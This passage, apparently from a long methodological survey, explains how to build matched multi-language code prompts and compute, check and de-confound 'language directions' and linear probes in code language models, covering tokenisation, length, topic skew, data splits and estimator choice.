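|---|---|---|---|
| Comment marker | `#` | `//` | No |
| Function keyword | `def` | `fn` | No |
| Types | `list[int]`, `int` (optional) | `&[i64]`, `i64` (required) | Only in both having them |
| New variable | `count = 0` | `let mut count = 0;` | No |
| Blocks | Colon and indentation | Braces | No |
| Return | `return count` | `return count;` | Nearly |
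| Length | 7 lines | 10 lines | Not without odd formatting |
| End of the text | `count` | `}` | Only by cutting or adding text |

Two of these rows involve a choice. Type annotations are optional in Python, and much Python code omits them. Including them means the contrast no longer measures whether the code has types, but it makes the Python prompts less typical. A Rust programmer would usually end the function with `count`, without `return` or a semicolon. Writing `return count;` brings the two versions closer but makes the Rust slightly unusual.

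Whether this is the right choice depends on the question. A researcher who considers the missing `return` part of what distinguishes Rust should leave the keyword out. The same goes for the loop, which many Rust programmers would replace with a chain of `iter`, `filter` and `count`. But if the Rust programs use such chains and the Python programs use loops, the direction also includes the difference between the two programming strategies. Writing each task both ways in both languages solves this but requires twice as many programs.

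The pair benefits from the fact that Python and Rust write function names in the same style. In Java the name would be `countAbove`. Zheng and colleagues followed each language's custom when they wrote HumanEval-X, so its Python and Java functions differ in naming style throughout. Keeping `count_above` in Java removes this difference but produces Java that few people would write. (Renaming the identifiers in both versions is also a useful control.)

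### Matching the text around the code

Models are sensitive to the comments, examples, labels and file headers in a prompt. Cassano and colleagues tried multi-line comments in place of single-line ones with Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. The share of correct solutions rose by 1.9% in Racket and fell by 3.1% in PHP. Perl function signatures don't name their arguments, and removing the line that named them lowered the share of correct Perl solutions by 8%. These figures measure accuracy, but something inside the model must have changed to produce them. If one side of a contrast has block comments and the other has line comments, the resulting direction will probably include some of that change.

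The position of the description also matters. In HumanEval-X, the description comes after the function's first line in Python and before it in the other four languages. A prompt that stops just before the body therefore ends with the description in Python and with the signature in Java, so a comparison at the last token compares the end of English text with the end of a line of code. The worked pair puts the comment above the function in both languages, which brings the endings closer, though the Python prompt still ends in a colon and the Rust prompt in a brace.

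A researcher can make the last token identical by adding the same English phrase after both programs, such as "This function returns". Any difference between the hidden states at that token then comes from the programs, though not necessarily from the programming language. The drawback is that the phrase leads the model to continue in English, so the hidden states may contain less information about the code than they would in the middle of a program.

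Language labels need the same care. Zheng and colleagues trained their model on files that begin with a comment such as `# language: Python`. Including this tag in the prompts adds the language's name to the contrast, while omitting it gives the model a format that was rare in its training data. Either choice is defensible if it is applied to both sides of the contrast.

### Taking the language out of a prompt

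The direct way to make a neutral prompt is to delete everything specific to one language from an existing prompt. For the worked pair, this means removing the signature, types, comment marker and code, which leaves a request to return how many numbers are above a limit.

Longer prompts are harder to strip of language cues. One HumanEval problem is to find the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list. Its description specifies a "tuple (a, b)", uses `None` for missing values, and includes examples such as `lsi([]) == (None, None)`. Even without the signature, the request reads like Python. MultiPL-E prompts also contain language cues, because its compilers adapt the wording to the target language. In the Perl version of another problem, a Python "dictionary" becomes a "hash" and `True` becomes `1`. The examples begin with Python's `>>>` in every language, so even a Rust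 prompt can contain a Python cue.

Rahman and colleagues used MultiPL-E for their neutral Python–C++ prompts. For four pairs of libraries, such as NumPy and CuPy, they had ChatGPT write 100 prompts for each side and 100 neutral ones. They screened all the neutral prompts for explicit cues. This catches "Python" or "NumPy", but it may miss "tuple", `None` or a function name in snake_case. When a model writes the prompts for each condition separately, they can also differ in subject and phrasing, because no NumPy prompt is matched to a particular CuPy prompt.

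Parallel prompts allow a stricter check. The researcher applies the same deletions to the Python, Rust and Perl versions of a problem and compares the results. If one version still contains "dictionary" and another "hash", the deletions have left a cue to the language. Identical results are a good sign, but a Python word such as "list" may still survive in all three.

The task itself can hint at a language. A request for a button on a web page suggests JavaScript however it is worded, and a request for a hardware driver suggests C. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences* deliberately sets project tasks for which Python is a poor choice, to see whether models still use it. Tasks like counting numbers above a limit are safer for a neutral prompt, though the model will still lean toward its default language.

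### Templates and natural code

A template is a fixed piece of text with slots for the parts that vary. Putting 20 function names and 10 constants into matching Python and Rust templates gives 200 almost perfectly matched pairs, but they all use the same construction. If it is a function that adds a constant, the resulting "Rust direction" may represent little more than the first line of a Rust function. Adding more names won't reveal this, so the number of templates is a better measure of a set's variety than the number of pairs.

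Kargaran and colleagues' translation prompts open with examples of this kind. The Java-to-Python version translates an empty string, an empty class, an integer variable and a method without parameters. Even in these examples, `doSomething` becomes `do_something`, so differences of convention remain in a template unless its author removes them. Templates are most useful when prompts have to line up almost token by token, as in a patching experiment with 64 templated pairs described in a later section.

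Natural code is the opposite case. For their neuron analysis, Kargaran and colleagues took 50,000 GitHub files in each of eleven languages (one of which is HTML, a markup language) and 50,000 Wikipedia articles for English. With that many files, chance differences hardly matter. If $\sigma$ is the typical distance of a single file's hidden state from its language's average, two sets of $n$ randomly drawn files differ by chance by about

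$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n},$$

which for 50,000 files is 0.6% of $\sigma$. Systematic differences remain, though. JavaScript files are more often about web pages and C files about devices and memory.

Filtering helps a little. Zheng and colleagues labelled part of their training files by file suffix and the repository's main language. From the files they collected themselves, they removed automatically generated code, very long lines, files with few letters, and files under 1 KB or over 100 KB. Similar rules make sense for prompts, as long as they apply to every language. They also reformatted their Python code to a standard style. This is harmless in training data, but in prompts it would add a formatting difference to a contrast between Python and Java.

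GeeksforGeeks programs use far more constructions than templates and match across languages far better than random files. But they are classroom exercises, and their lengths still differ by language, with C# programs in XLCoST averaging 36 lines and Python programs 21. I would not call any of the three sources best, and using two is better than perfecting one. If a direction computed from templates also separates GeeksforGeeks programs by language, it can't be just a product of the template. If a direction computed from raw files fails to separate templates by language, it probably depends heavily on what the files are about.

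### Checking that the programs do the same thing

Two versions of a program can share a name and a comment and still compute different things. The collections use different checks for this. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) lists the validation method as an online judge for Google Code Jam solutions and matching comments for XLCoST. The judge runs each submission on test inputs, so two programs that pass behave alike on those inputs, but one may use recursion and the other a loop. Matching comments suggest that two programs have the same structure, but no one has run the programs.

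Many XLCoST programs don't compile. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tried to compile them and kept only the pairs in which both programs passed. This left 5,251 of the 9,450 Java–C++ training pairs, a loss of 44%. Compiling is a weaker test in some languages than in others, since Python's compile step finds little besides syntax errors.

Unit tests are better if there are enough of them. *DolphCoder* (2024) describes HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval because the original ones may be insufficient. When *MORepair* (2024) added stricter tests to HumanEval-X, some of the C++ reference solutions failed and had to be corrected.

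The tests should include inputs that are known to give different results in the different languages. Dividing −7 by 2 as whole numbers gives −4 with Python's `//` and −3 in Rust, so a test with only positive numbers would pass both versions of a function that halves its input. Zheng and colleagues found that Python's `round` rounds halves to the nearest even number, unlike the other languages' equivalents, and that Python's `bin` adds a prefix to binary numbers that Java's equivalent leaves out. They changed the expected outputs to suit each language. This is sensible in a benchmark, but the Python and Java functions are then no longer quite the same, so for a contrast it is simpler to drop these tasks.

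A few undetected errors won't change a direction much. In the invented example from the first section, doubling and reversing are about 4.5 apart within Python. If 5% of the Rust programs solved the wrong task and each was shifted by that distance in the same direction, the Rust mean would move by 0.22, while the languages are 4.1 apart. Errors are more serious when they are common in one language and rare in the other, which is likely when only one side is a model's translation.

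### Splitting by problem

The last step is to separate the prompts that produce a direction or train a probe from the prompts that test it. All versions of a problem have to go to the same side. If a researcher splits the 820 HumanEval-X solutions into random halves, the chance that a given test program has at least one translation in the training half is about

$$1 - \left(\tfrac12\right)^4 = 94\%.$$

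So nearly every test problem would be familiar, although no test program is.

If versions of the same problem appear in both the training and test data, a probe for the task scores too high, because it was trained on the same problem with the same variable names in another language. A probe for the language can score too low, because if it has memorised that `count_above` goes with Python, it will mislabel the Rust version. A direction also fits the pairs used to compute it slightly better than it fits new ones, because each pair deviates from the average in its own way.

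Rahman and colleagues randomly split their prompts in half, using one half to choose the layer and the other for the final evaluation. They don't mention keeping all versions of a problem in the same half, or using a separate set of problems to compute the direction. Three groups of problems would be cleaner, one for each purpose.

Different problems can also be near copies. Zhu and colleagues found one exercise on checking whether a large number is divisible by 3 and another on checking whether it is divisible by 53. They grouped problems with similar descriptions and assigned whole groups to training, validation or testing, in a ratio of about 85:5:10. *Bridging the Programming Language Gap* (2026) relies on this split to keep highly similar problems from appearing in more than one set. But the grouping compares only wording, so two differently worded descriptions of the same exercise could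 still end up in different sets.

Testing on a second collection may not solve the problem, because collections can overlap. *Execution-based Code Generation* found that about 30% of the functions in TransCoder's test set, another collection from GeeksforGeeks, also occur in XLCoST. HumanEval-X, HumanEvalPack and the HumanEval part of MultiPL-E all descend from the same 164 problems, so if a direction is computed on one and tested on another, nearly every test problem was also used to compute the direction. Using the same split by original HumanEval problem number for all three prevents this.

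## What else differs between the prompts, and how to check

Even the two closely matched versions of `count_above` differ in eight ways, and most prompt sets match less well. Any difference that recurs across pairs becomes part of the language direction. Comparing programs within a single language can reveal such differences. If long Python programs score higher than short ones on the "Rust direction", that direction contains something related to length, since the language is the same. The same comparison works for any property that varies within a language.

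| Property | How it enters the direction | Sign that it is there | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and punctuation | The vectors for `fn` or `{` are in the residual stream from the start | Word counts sort the prompts as well as the probe does | Compare hidden states at tokens that both versions share |
| Tokenisation and whitespace | The same name or bracket becomes different tokens | Reformatting a program changes its score | One formatting standard per language, and a second model with another tokenizer |
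| Length | Attention draws on more text before the last token | Scores rise with length within one language | Match token counts, or correct for them |
| Last token | The hidden state includes that token's own vector | The two sides separate before the first layer | Read both prompts at the same token |
| Identifier style | Casing changes the tokens in a name | Renaming changes the score | The same names on both sides |
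| Comments and licence headers | They add English text about other things | Deleting them changes the score | Delete them, or use the same text on both sides |
| Subject matter | Prompts on one topic share a component | The direction sorts Python programs by topic | The same mix of topics on both sides |
| Paradigm | Recursion and loops may differ inside the model | The direction separates the two within one language | Write each task both ways |
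| Training frequency | The model predicts common languages more confidently | Within one language, scores follow how improbable the model finds the text | Compare languages of similar frequency |
| The language's name | The word "Rust" has a vector of its own | A Python program that mentions Rust scores higher | Remove the name, or mention both languages on both sides |

### Keywords, tokens and whitespace

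Keywords alone usually reveal the language. *Compressed code* (2026) collects 276 reserved keywords from popular languages and uses them as language markers in tokenizers. *Algorithmic Programming Language Identification* (2011) describes a program that identifies a file's language from keywords, operators, comment markers, and the first word and last character of each line.

A probe therefore needs a harder test, such as prompts with misleading keywords. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports such a test for probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 60% of the time. Classifiers that used words, word sequences or sentence embeddings did so 36% to 39% of the time. An equivalent for code would be a Python program that prints Rust source. The Rust keywords would shift a keyword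 count toward Rust, but a representation of the language being written should still indicate Python.

Tokenizers add differences that a programmer wouldn't notice. For example, a tokenizer may split `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, but split `. factorial` into `.` and ` factorial`. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) tested nine code models on Java and Python programs before and after inserting optional spaces or changing the casing of identifiers, neither of which affects what a program does. Casing changes flipped the model's answer between correct and incorrect for 9.3% of the inputs they altered, and spacing changes did so for 8.3%.

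They also compared hidden states in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at the last token of each altered stretch. The cosine similarity between the two versions started near 0 at the input layer, rose and mostly levelled off in the middle layers, and fell again at the end. For a few rules, such as writing `( )` for `()`, it stayed low in the middle layers too. When they subtracted the original version's hidden states from the altered version's and plotted the results, casing and spacing changes formed separate groups. Such plots can make groups look more distinct than they are, but changing the casing alone seems to produce a fairly consistent difference, which a difference in means would pick up.

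Layout also varies by language. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of tokens in source files that come from indentation, line breaks and spaces that could be removed without changing the program. The share was 14.7% in Java, 13.2% in both C# and C++, and 4.0% in Python. Python needs most of its layout, whereas a whole Java method can be written on one line, as *Building Whitespace-Sensitive Languages Using Whitespace-Insensitive Components* (2025) points out.

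Removing the optional layout barely affected average performance in Pan and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, solved 79.1% of the completion tasks with it and 80.0% without it. This is compatible with the flips in *TokDrift*, because flips in opposite directions cancel in an average. Average accuracy there changed by at most 2.9 points for any rule. Layout can still affect a direction, because hidden states can differ even when accuracy is the same. Pan and colleagues first put all their programs into a standard style for each language, which is an easy precaution for prompts too.

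*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) provides software that measures how a tokenizer treats code, including the share of identifiers it splits into several tokens and how often token boundaries line up with grammatical units such as names and operators. If the tokenizer splits far more names in the Rust prompts than in the Python ones, the researcher can choose shorter names. Repeating the study on a model with a different tokenizer also helps, but Li and colleagues note that Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder use the same one. Agreement between those two models is therefore not evidence about the effect of tokenisation.

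### Length and the last token

Program length is a basic property that *INSPECT* (2023) includes among its probing tasks for code models, but it can also be mistaken for the property a study means to measure. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026), the task is to estimate how many propositions an English sentence contains. The number of tokens alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the right answer, higher than two of the three probes. Comparing pairs of sentences with exactly the same length revealed a difference that the raw correlations would have hidden. The probes still carried information on these pairs, while CPIDR, an established counting tool, did worse than chance.

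In XLCoST, C# programs are on average 15 lines longer than Python programs. If lengths in each language followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 lines (an invented figure), a length cutoff halfway between the averages would sort 69% of the programs into the correct language. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) handles such length differences by histogram matching, choosing prompts so that both sets have the same share of their prompts in each length band.

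Histogram matching on length can break the task pairing in parallel code. The Rust version of a task tends to be longer than the Python version, so a researcher who equalizes lengths has to pair short Rust tasks with long Python tasks. Correcting for length afterwards avoids this. Suppose each extra line raises the score by 0.1 within each language, and the Rust versions are three lines longer on average. Length then accounts for a difference of about 0.3 in the score between the languages. This estimate is rough because longer programs also tend to solve harder problems.

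Multiple-choice studies can control for the last token by randomising which answer letter stands for which behaviour, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi did in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024). Programs have no answer letter, but they often share lines. Both versions of `count_above` contain `if n > limit`, so a researcher can compare them at the `>`, provided the tokenizer splits that line the same way in both.

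If activations still have to be read at the last token, a probe on the input embeddings can serve as a baseline. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) includes such a probe. For a language probe, this baseline shows how well the language can be predicted from the last token before the model has computed anything.

### Names, comments and mentions of the language

Identifiers in different programming languages may differ more in casing than in wording. *On the Generation, Structure, and Semantics of Grammar Patterns* (2020) found no significant difference between Java and C/C++ in the grammatical patterns of names, such as a verb followed by a noun. The comparison did not control for paradigm or problem domain, so it is modest evidence.

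Using the same new names in both prompts removes the casing difference. Renaming leaves a program's logic unchanged, so *When Names Disappear* (2025) uses it to separate what a model learns from names and what it learns from logic. But renaming can change the tokenisation. In *TokDrift*, DeepSeek-Coder-33B's answers flipped in 10.8% of cases when a new casing changed how the tokeniser split a name, and in 6.6% when it didn't. Replacement names that are a single token in every version avoid most of this problem.

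Licence headers are mainly a problem in raw files. Suppose a header makes up a fifth of the tokens in a file, and 60% of the Rust files have one but only 20% of the Python files do. If a study averages hidden states over the whole file, the difference between the Rust and Python averages then includes 8% (0.4 × 0.2) of the difference between header text and ordinary code. This matters more when the two languages' averages are close together. A study that reads only the last token is less affected, because the header can influence that token's hidden state only through attention.

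To check whether the Rust direction partly represents the word "Rust", one can add the comment `# Ported from Rust` to some Python programs. If their scores on the direction jump, it does.

### A direction that is mostly about the topic

Researchers can easily overlook differences in subject matter, because each prompt looks fine by itself. Suppose 90% of the Rust prompts in a set concern systems programming, such as memory and devices, but only 10% of the Python prompts do. In an invented model, switching from Python to Rust moves the hidden state by 1 along one axis, $\ell$, and switching to systems programming moves it by 2 along a perpendicular axis, $t$. The difference in means is

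$$v = \ell + (0.9-0.1)\cdot 2\,t = \ell + 1.6\,t,$$

$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{1.6}{\sqrt{1+1.6^2}}\approx 0.85,\qquad \cos(v,\ell)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1.6^2}}\approx 0.53.$$

So the "Rust direction" is closer to systems programming than to Rust. It can still look successful, because a cutoff halfway between the Rust and Python means sorts 90% of the prompts correctly. But it misclassifies every Rust program on another topic and every Python program about systems. On a test set with an even mix of topics in both languages, its accuracy is 50%.

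The topics don't have to match perfectly. If the share of prompts about systems programming differs by $d$ between the two sets, the cosine between the contrast direction and the language axis is $1/\sqrt{1+4d^2}$. A gap of 10 percentage points gives a cosine of 0.98, and a gap of 50 points gives 0.71.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) created this kind of skew on purpose. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. None was a programming language, though the wider AxBench pool includes some concepts about code, such as Java output commands. They sorted the example prompts into five topic groups and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from one group. They then steered a model with the resulting vectors, and a second model rated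 the output from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency.

One method takes the mean for the target concept and subtracts the average of all the concepts' means. Its score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed one, and its vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. (This is close to the invented figure by coincidence.) When the researchers removed the known topic direction from the vector, the score was 0.583. Their own method, which does not use topic labels, scored 0.543 on the skewed set, with a cosine of 0.071.

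Their method filters the vector by comparing how far each concept's hidden states spread. Let $\mu_G$ be the average of all the class means. For a class $c$, which would be a language in a study of code, the scatter matrix $S_c$ is the average of $(h-\mu_G)(h-\mu_G)^\top$ over its prompts. For a direction $u$ of length 1, $u^\top S_c\,u$ is then the mean squared distance of the class from $\mu_G$ along $u$. For a target class $t$, the method computes

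$$A_t = S_t - r\,\overline{S}_{\text{others}},$$

where $\overline{S}_{\text{others}}$ is the average scatter of the other classes and $r$ sets how much it counts. It keeps the $k$ perpendicular directions with the highest values of $u^\top A_t\,u$, which are the leading eigenvectors of $A_t$. Projecting $\mu_t-\mu_G$ onto them gives the steering vector. The projection favours directions along which the target is far from the common average and the other classes are not.

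Suppose a researcher applies this to Rust and eight other languages, and half of the prompts in each of the other eight are about systems programming. The mean squared distance along the topic axis is 0.87 for Rust and 1.01 for the others, and along Rust's own axis it is 0.79 for Rust and 0.01 for the others. With $r=1$ the method correctly favours the language axis. If only 10% of the other languages' prompts are about systems programming, the mean squared distance along the topic axis becomes 2.38 for Rust and 0.39 for the others. With $r=1$ the method then keeps the topic as if it were part of Rust, although a large enough $r$ would suppress it. So the projection suppresses confounds best when they also vary within the other classes, and less well when they occur almost only in the Rust prompts.

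The method works poorly for a contrast between only two languages, because the two means are at equal distances on opposite sides of $\mu_G$. With $r=1$, their contributions to $A_t$ cancel, leaving only the spread within each language. Xenos and colleagues found that adding 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the benefit. If a researcher can label the topics, it is simpler to balance them, which prevents the problem, or to subtract the known topic direction, which scored higher than the projection in this experiment.

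### Paradigm and training frequency

Paradigm, the general style that programs in a language are expected to follow, is difficult to separate from the language itself. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) groups programming languages into families by features such as typing, loops, and the functional operations map and filter. Writing each task both as a loop and as a recursive function balances the strategy, but that may not be enough. Christensen and colleagues took the internal state for a strategy from a prompt in one language and inserted it into a run in another. Whether the second program adopted the strategy depended heavily on both languages. They conclude that a state computed from a function and a language can already include the way that language would normally carry out the function. In that case, the state is not simply the sum of a language part and a strategy part, so it is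 worth computing separate directions for loops and recursion and comparing them.

The evidence on training frequency is indirect. Rahman and colleagues found that common languages and libraries were generally easier to steer toward than rarer ones such as Boost and CuPy, but these languages and libraries differ in more than popularity. *TokDrift* offers a comparison within one language. Java code on GitHub contains `()` about 144 million times and `( )` about 195,000 times, and inserting that space was among the most disruptive changes. Inserting a space after a period was also among the most disruptive, but the resulting form is far less rare, at 16% of the usual form's frequency in Java and 38% in Python, so rarity is at best part of the explanation.

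Researchers can't match Rust and Python on how often they appear in the training data after a model has been trained. They can still take the direction that separates the two languages and score valid Python written in a rare style along it. If this Python scores closer to Rust than ordinary Python does, the direction partly represents how unusual the text is.

### A procedure for checking a prompt set

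1. **Train a classifier on length alone, then on token counts.** *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats the strongest classifier that uses features of the prompt. The margin must also exceed the variation between test splits. After matching, the length classifier should be close to chance. Token counts will identify the input language almost perfectly, so a probe has no room to do better on ordinary prompts. It then has to prove itself on shared tokens or on misleading prompts.

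2. **Shuffle the labels.** With contrast pairs, this means swapping the two sides of randomly chosen pairs and computing the direction again. In the example from the first section, the pair differences were (4, 1), (3, 2) and (5, 0), and the direction had length 4.1. The other ways of assigning the sides give lengths of 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0. The true labels win, but among four possibilities they would do so a quarter of the time by luck. Ten pairs give 512 possibilities. For probes, *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* gives each word type a random label, to see how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. None of this detects a confound, since a direction made entirely of length would pass too.

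3. **Rename the identifiers.** Use the same new names in both versions, compute the direction again, and take its cosine with the original. Two directions from random halves of the problems show how much this cosine varies by chance. If renaming lowers it further, the names contributed.

4. **Remove comments and licence headers.** Compare the directions in the same way. If removing the comments changes the direction, a second run with identical comments on both sides shows whether the difference between the comments was responsible.

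5. **Balance the topics.** The simplest design has four equal groups, namely Rust and Python programs about systems and about something else. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses the same design for test-like and everyday prompts, crossed with the format of a benchmark or a casual chat. When each kind of prompt came in only one format, probes could reach nearly 100% accuracy from the format alone.

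6. **Hold out a source.** Compute the direction on HumanEval-X, for instance, and test it on GeeksforGeeks programs. First, train a probe to predict the source, as in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026). If all the Rust prompts come from one collection and all the Python prompts from another, source and language are the same label, and no later analysis can separate them. The new source should also look different. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probe accuracy across 40 sets of English sentences was related to how similar the sets were in length and vocabulary, although this did not explain away the probes' success.

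7. **Compare two languages with similar syntax.** Java and C# share braces, semicolons, type declarations and many keywords. If the method separates Rust from Python but not Java from C#, it may depend mostly on syntax. Kargaran and colleagues could not identify language-specific neurons for Java or C# in Llama 3.1, although they could for most other languages. This fits a large role for syntax, but the model might also distinguish the two by a combination of neurons that respond to both.

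### Whether syntax is a confound

These controls could remove too much. One control in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* fits a regression from format features to hidden states, subtracts the prediction, and probes what remains. This is sensible for reasoning modes, because a puzzle can have two or five answer options and still require deduction. But if every Rust prompt contains `fn` and no Python prompt does, the presence of `fn` and the language label are the same variable, so subtracting what `fn` predicts also removes the difference between the languages.

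Arguably, such a study should measure syntax. *Machine Learning Based Source Code Classification Using Syntax Oriented Features* (2017) mentions the natural idea of identifying a program's language by finding the grammar that accepts it. On this view, a Rust program without `fn`, braces and type declarations is no longer a Rust program, so the model has nothing left to recognise. Much JavaScript is also valid TypeScript, and when a program is valid in both, nothing in its text determines which of the two languages it is.

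The opposing argument is that syntax is too superficial an explanation. A direction that responds to braces and semicolons would group Rust with Java, C and C#, so calling it the model's representation of Rust would be misleading. Languages also differ in what the same text means. The expression `7 / 2` gives 3.5 in Python and 3 in Rust, so a model that predicts both results correctly must be using the surrounding program to interpret it. A study that only compares programs with different syntax can't show whether the direction it finds reflects this difference in meaning.

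I think both arguments are right, but about different claims. Keywords and required punctuation are legitimate evidence that a model recognises Rust code. The confounds for that claim are anything that could change while the program remained valid Rust, such as its topic, comments, names and most of its layout. If the claim is that the model represents Rust as something more than its syntax, keywords are a confound too. The evidence then has to come from places where the text is the same but the right answer depends on the language, as with the `7 / 2`. The earlier code still has to reveal the language, but a keyword detector alone would not produce the right answer.

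## Computing language directions and training probes

To compute a language direction or train a probe, a researcher has to choose which tokens and which layer to take vectors from, and which estimator to use. The estimator is the calculation that turns two sets of vectors into one direction. Each of these choices can change what the direction represents.

### Which tokens to read

Most probing studies read the last token, because only its hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. But that hidden state also depends on which token it is. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) trained a probe on the last token to separate human text from ChatGPT's. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. When the researchers ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it scored punctuation highest. A Rust probe could similarly succeed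 by detecting `}` if more of the Rust prompts ended in it.

Averaging over the last few tokens helps only if those tokens vary. A Rust program may end in three closing braces, so the average would still mostly reflect closing braces.

Averaging hidden states over the whole program makes the result depend less on any single token, but it weakens a signal that appears on only a few tokens. If being in Rust shifts the hidden state by 5 on a tenth of the tokens and not at all on the rest, the average shifts by 0.5. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) averaged over long stretches of code and left out the first 50 tokens to avoid licence text. They warn that an average can't distinguish a feature for French from one for French nouns, so they went back to individual tokens before interpreting a neuron. In code, an average likewise can't distinguish a neuron that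 responds throughout Java from one that responds only to `import` lines.

A smaller decision is how to weight the programs. Averaging within each program, then across programs, gives every program the same weight. Pooling all tokens instead makes a 2,000-token program count ten times as much as a 200-token one.

A probe can also learn which tokens to use. Kantamneni and colleagues trained one that computes

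$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(h_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s\cdot q}},$$

where the learned vector $q$ sets each token's weight and $v$ is the direction along which the probe scores it. On code, such a probe could put nearly all its weight on `fn`. Its accuracy would then be excellent and would reveal little beyond the presence of a keyword.

### Which layer to use

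Middle layers are a reasonable starting point. Im and Li extracted steering directions from different layers of a 7B Llama chat model, and the results improved up to about layer 13 and then declined. Of the four places they compared within a layer, the residual stream after the feed-forward block generally worked best. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, ordinary probes did best at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and, by a slim margin, at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B.

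These results are averages over many tasks or concern behaviours such as refusal, so they don't show which layer is best for a programming language. Keywords make the input language readable from the earliest layers, but the output language may only become readable in later ones.

Trying every layer and reporting the best one inflates the result. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% at each of 32 layers and the test set has 100 programs. Each measured accuracy would typically be off by 4 percentage points, and if the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 88%. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers make similar errors, but the layer should still be chosen on problems outside the test set.

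The length of a direction is also a poor guide to the best layer. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth as each layer adds to them, so a Rust direction that is longer at layer 25 than at layer 10 need not distinguish Rust more clearly there. Dividing the length by the typical spread within one language gives a fairer comparison.

### Four estimators on the same hidden states

In the ideal case where every pair differs by the same vector $v^*$, the difference in means recovers it exactly. The other estimators that Im and Li examine may not recover it, and the six invented hidden states from the first section show why.

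| Estimator | Direction for Rust against Python | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (4, 1) | 1 |
| First principal component of the pair differences | (1, −1) | 0.51 |
| First principal component of all six hidden states | (1, −0.73) | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | (5, 2) | 0.99 |

The first principal component of the pair differences is the direction in which they vary most. The standard calculation subtracts the average difference first, which removes the shift between the languages that the researcher wants to find. In the example, two pairs differ from the average by (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the component points exactly along (1, −1). In the ideal case, where every pair has the same difference, the component is undefined. Swapping the two sides of a random half of the pairs beforehand avoids this problem, because the average is then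 close to zero and the shift between the languages becomes the main variation.

The first principal component of all the hidden states captures the difference between languages only if language is the largest source of variation. In the example, the hidden states vary more between tasks than between languages. In one of Im and Li's datasets, the two sides of the contrast differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the first principal component.

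Logistic regression fits a direction to classify the prompts. If training starts from zero with equally many prompts on both sides, its first step is proportional to the difference in means, and a strong penalty on large weights keeps it close to that direction. If there is no penalty and a line can separate the data perfectly, the direction gradually approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the sides, here (5, 2), and the vector keeps getting longer. The example has only two numbers per hidden state. With 4,096 numbers and 60 prompts, many directions separate the training data perfectly, so the result depends more on the training details.

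The length of a classifier's vector therefore has little to do with the size of the shift. Im and Li followed earlier work and rescaled it to the standard deviation along its direction, which made it much shorter than $v^*$ in their illustration. When they steered the 7B model on multiple-choice questions, the difference in means did best for all seven behaviours. In free-form answers, it did best for four and the classifier did best for the other three. The classifier may have done worse on multiple choice partly because its vector was still too short after scaling, since they multiplied each vector by at most 3.

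Logistic regression is still worth considering for a researcher who only wants to detect the language. Suppose a switch from Python to Rust adds 1 to each of two numbers, and within each language the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 3. The mean difference is (1, 1), and a cutoff along it classifies 62% of prompts correctly. The best linear classifier uses the direction (1, 1/9), which mostly ignores the noisier second number, and gets 70%. But adding (1, 1/9) to a Python hidden state would raise the second number by only 1/9, when the switch to Rust raises it by 1. Kantamneni and colleagues tried five ordinary probing methods, including small neural networks, and logistic regression most often performed best.

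### Whether the pairs agree

The simplest way to check a direction is to compute it separately for each pair and take the average cosine between the pairs' directions. In the invented example, the average is 0.91.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) applied this check to French and English in Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers. They wrote 30 pairs of French and English sentences with the same meaning, subtracted the English hidden state from the French one at the last token, and averaged the differences at each layer. Agreement between the pairs peaked at layer 1, declined through the middle layers, recovered partly at layers 22 to 25, and dropped again at layer 31. They conclude that the direction is geometrically meaningful only at layers 0 to 5.

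Yet their probes, trained on paired sentences at each layer, confidently classified natural French as French at every layer. Both results can be true if the shift that all pairs share is small compared with what is particular to each sentence. If the pair-specific parts are unrelated and equally long, and $c$ is the average cosine between pairs, then a direction from $n$ pairs has a cosine of about

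$$\sqrt{\frac{nc}{1+(n-1)c}}$$

with the direction that unlimited pairs would give. The same assumptions predict how well two halves of the data agree. For 30 pairs:

| Average cosine between pairs | Cosine between two halves | Cosine with the direction from unlimited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

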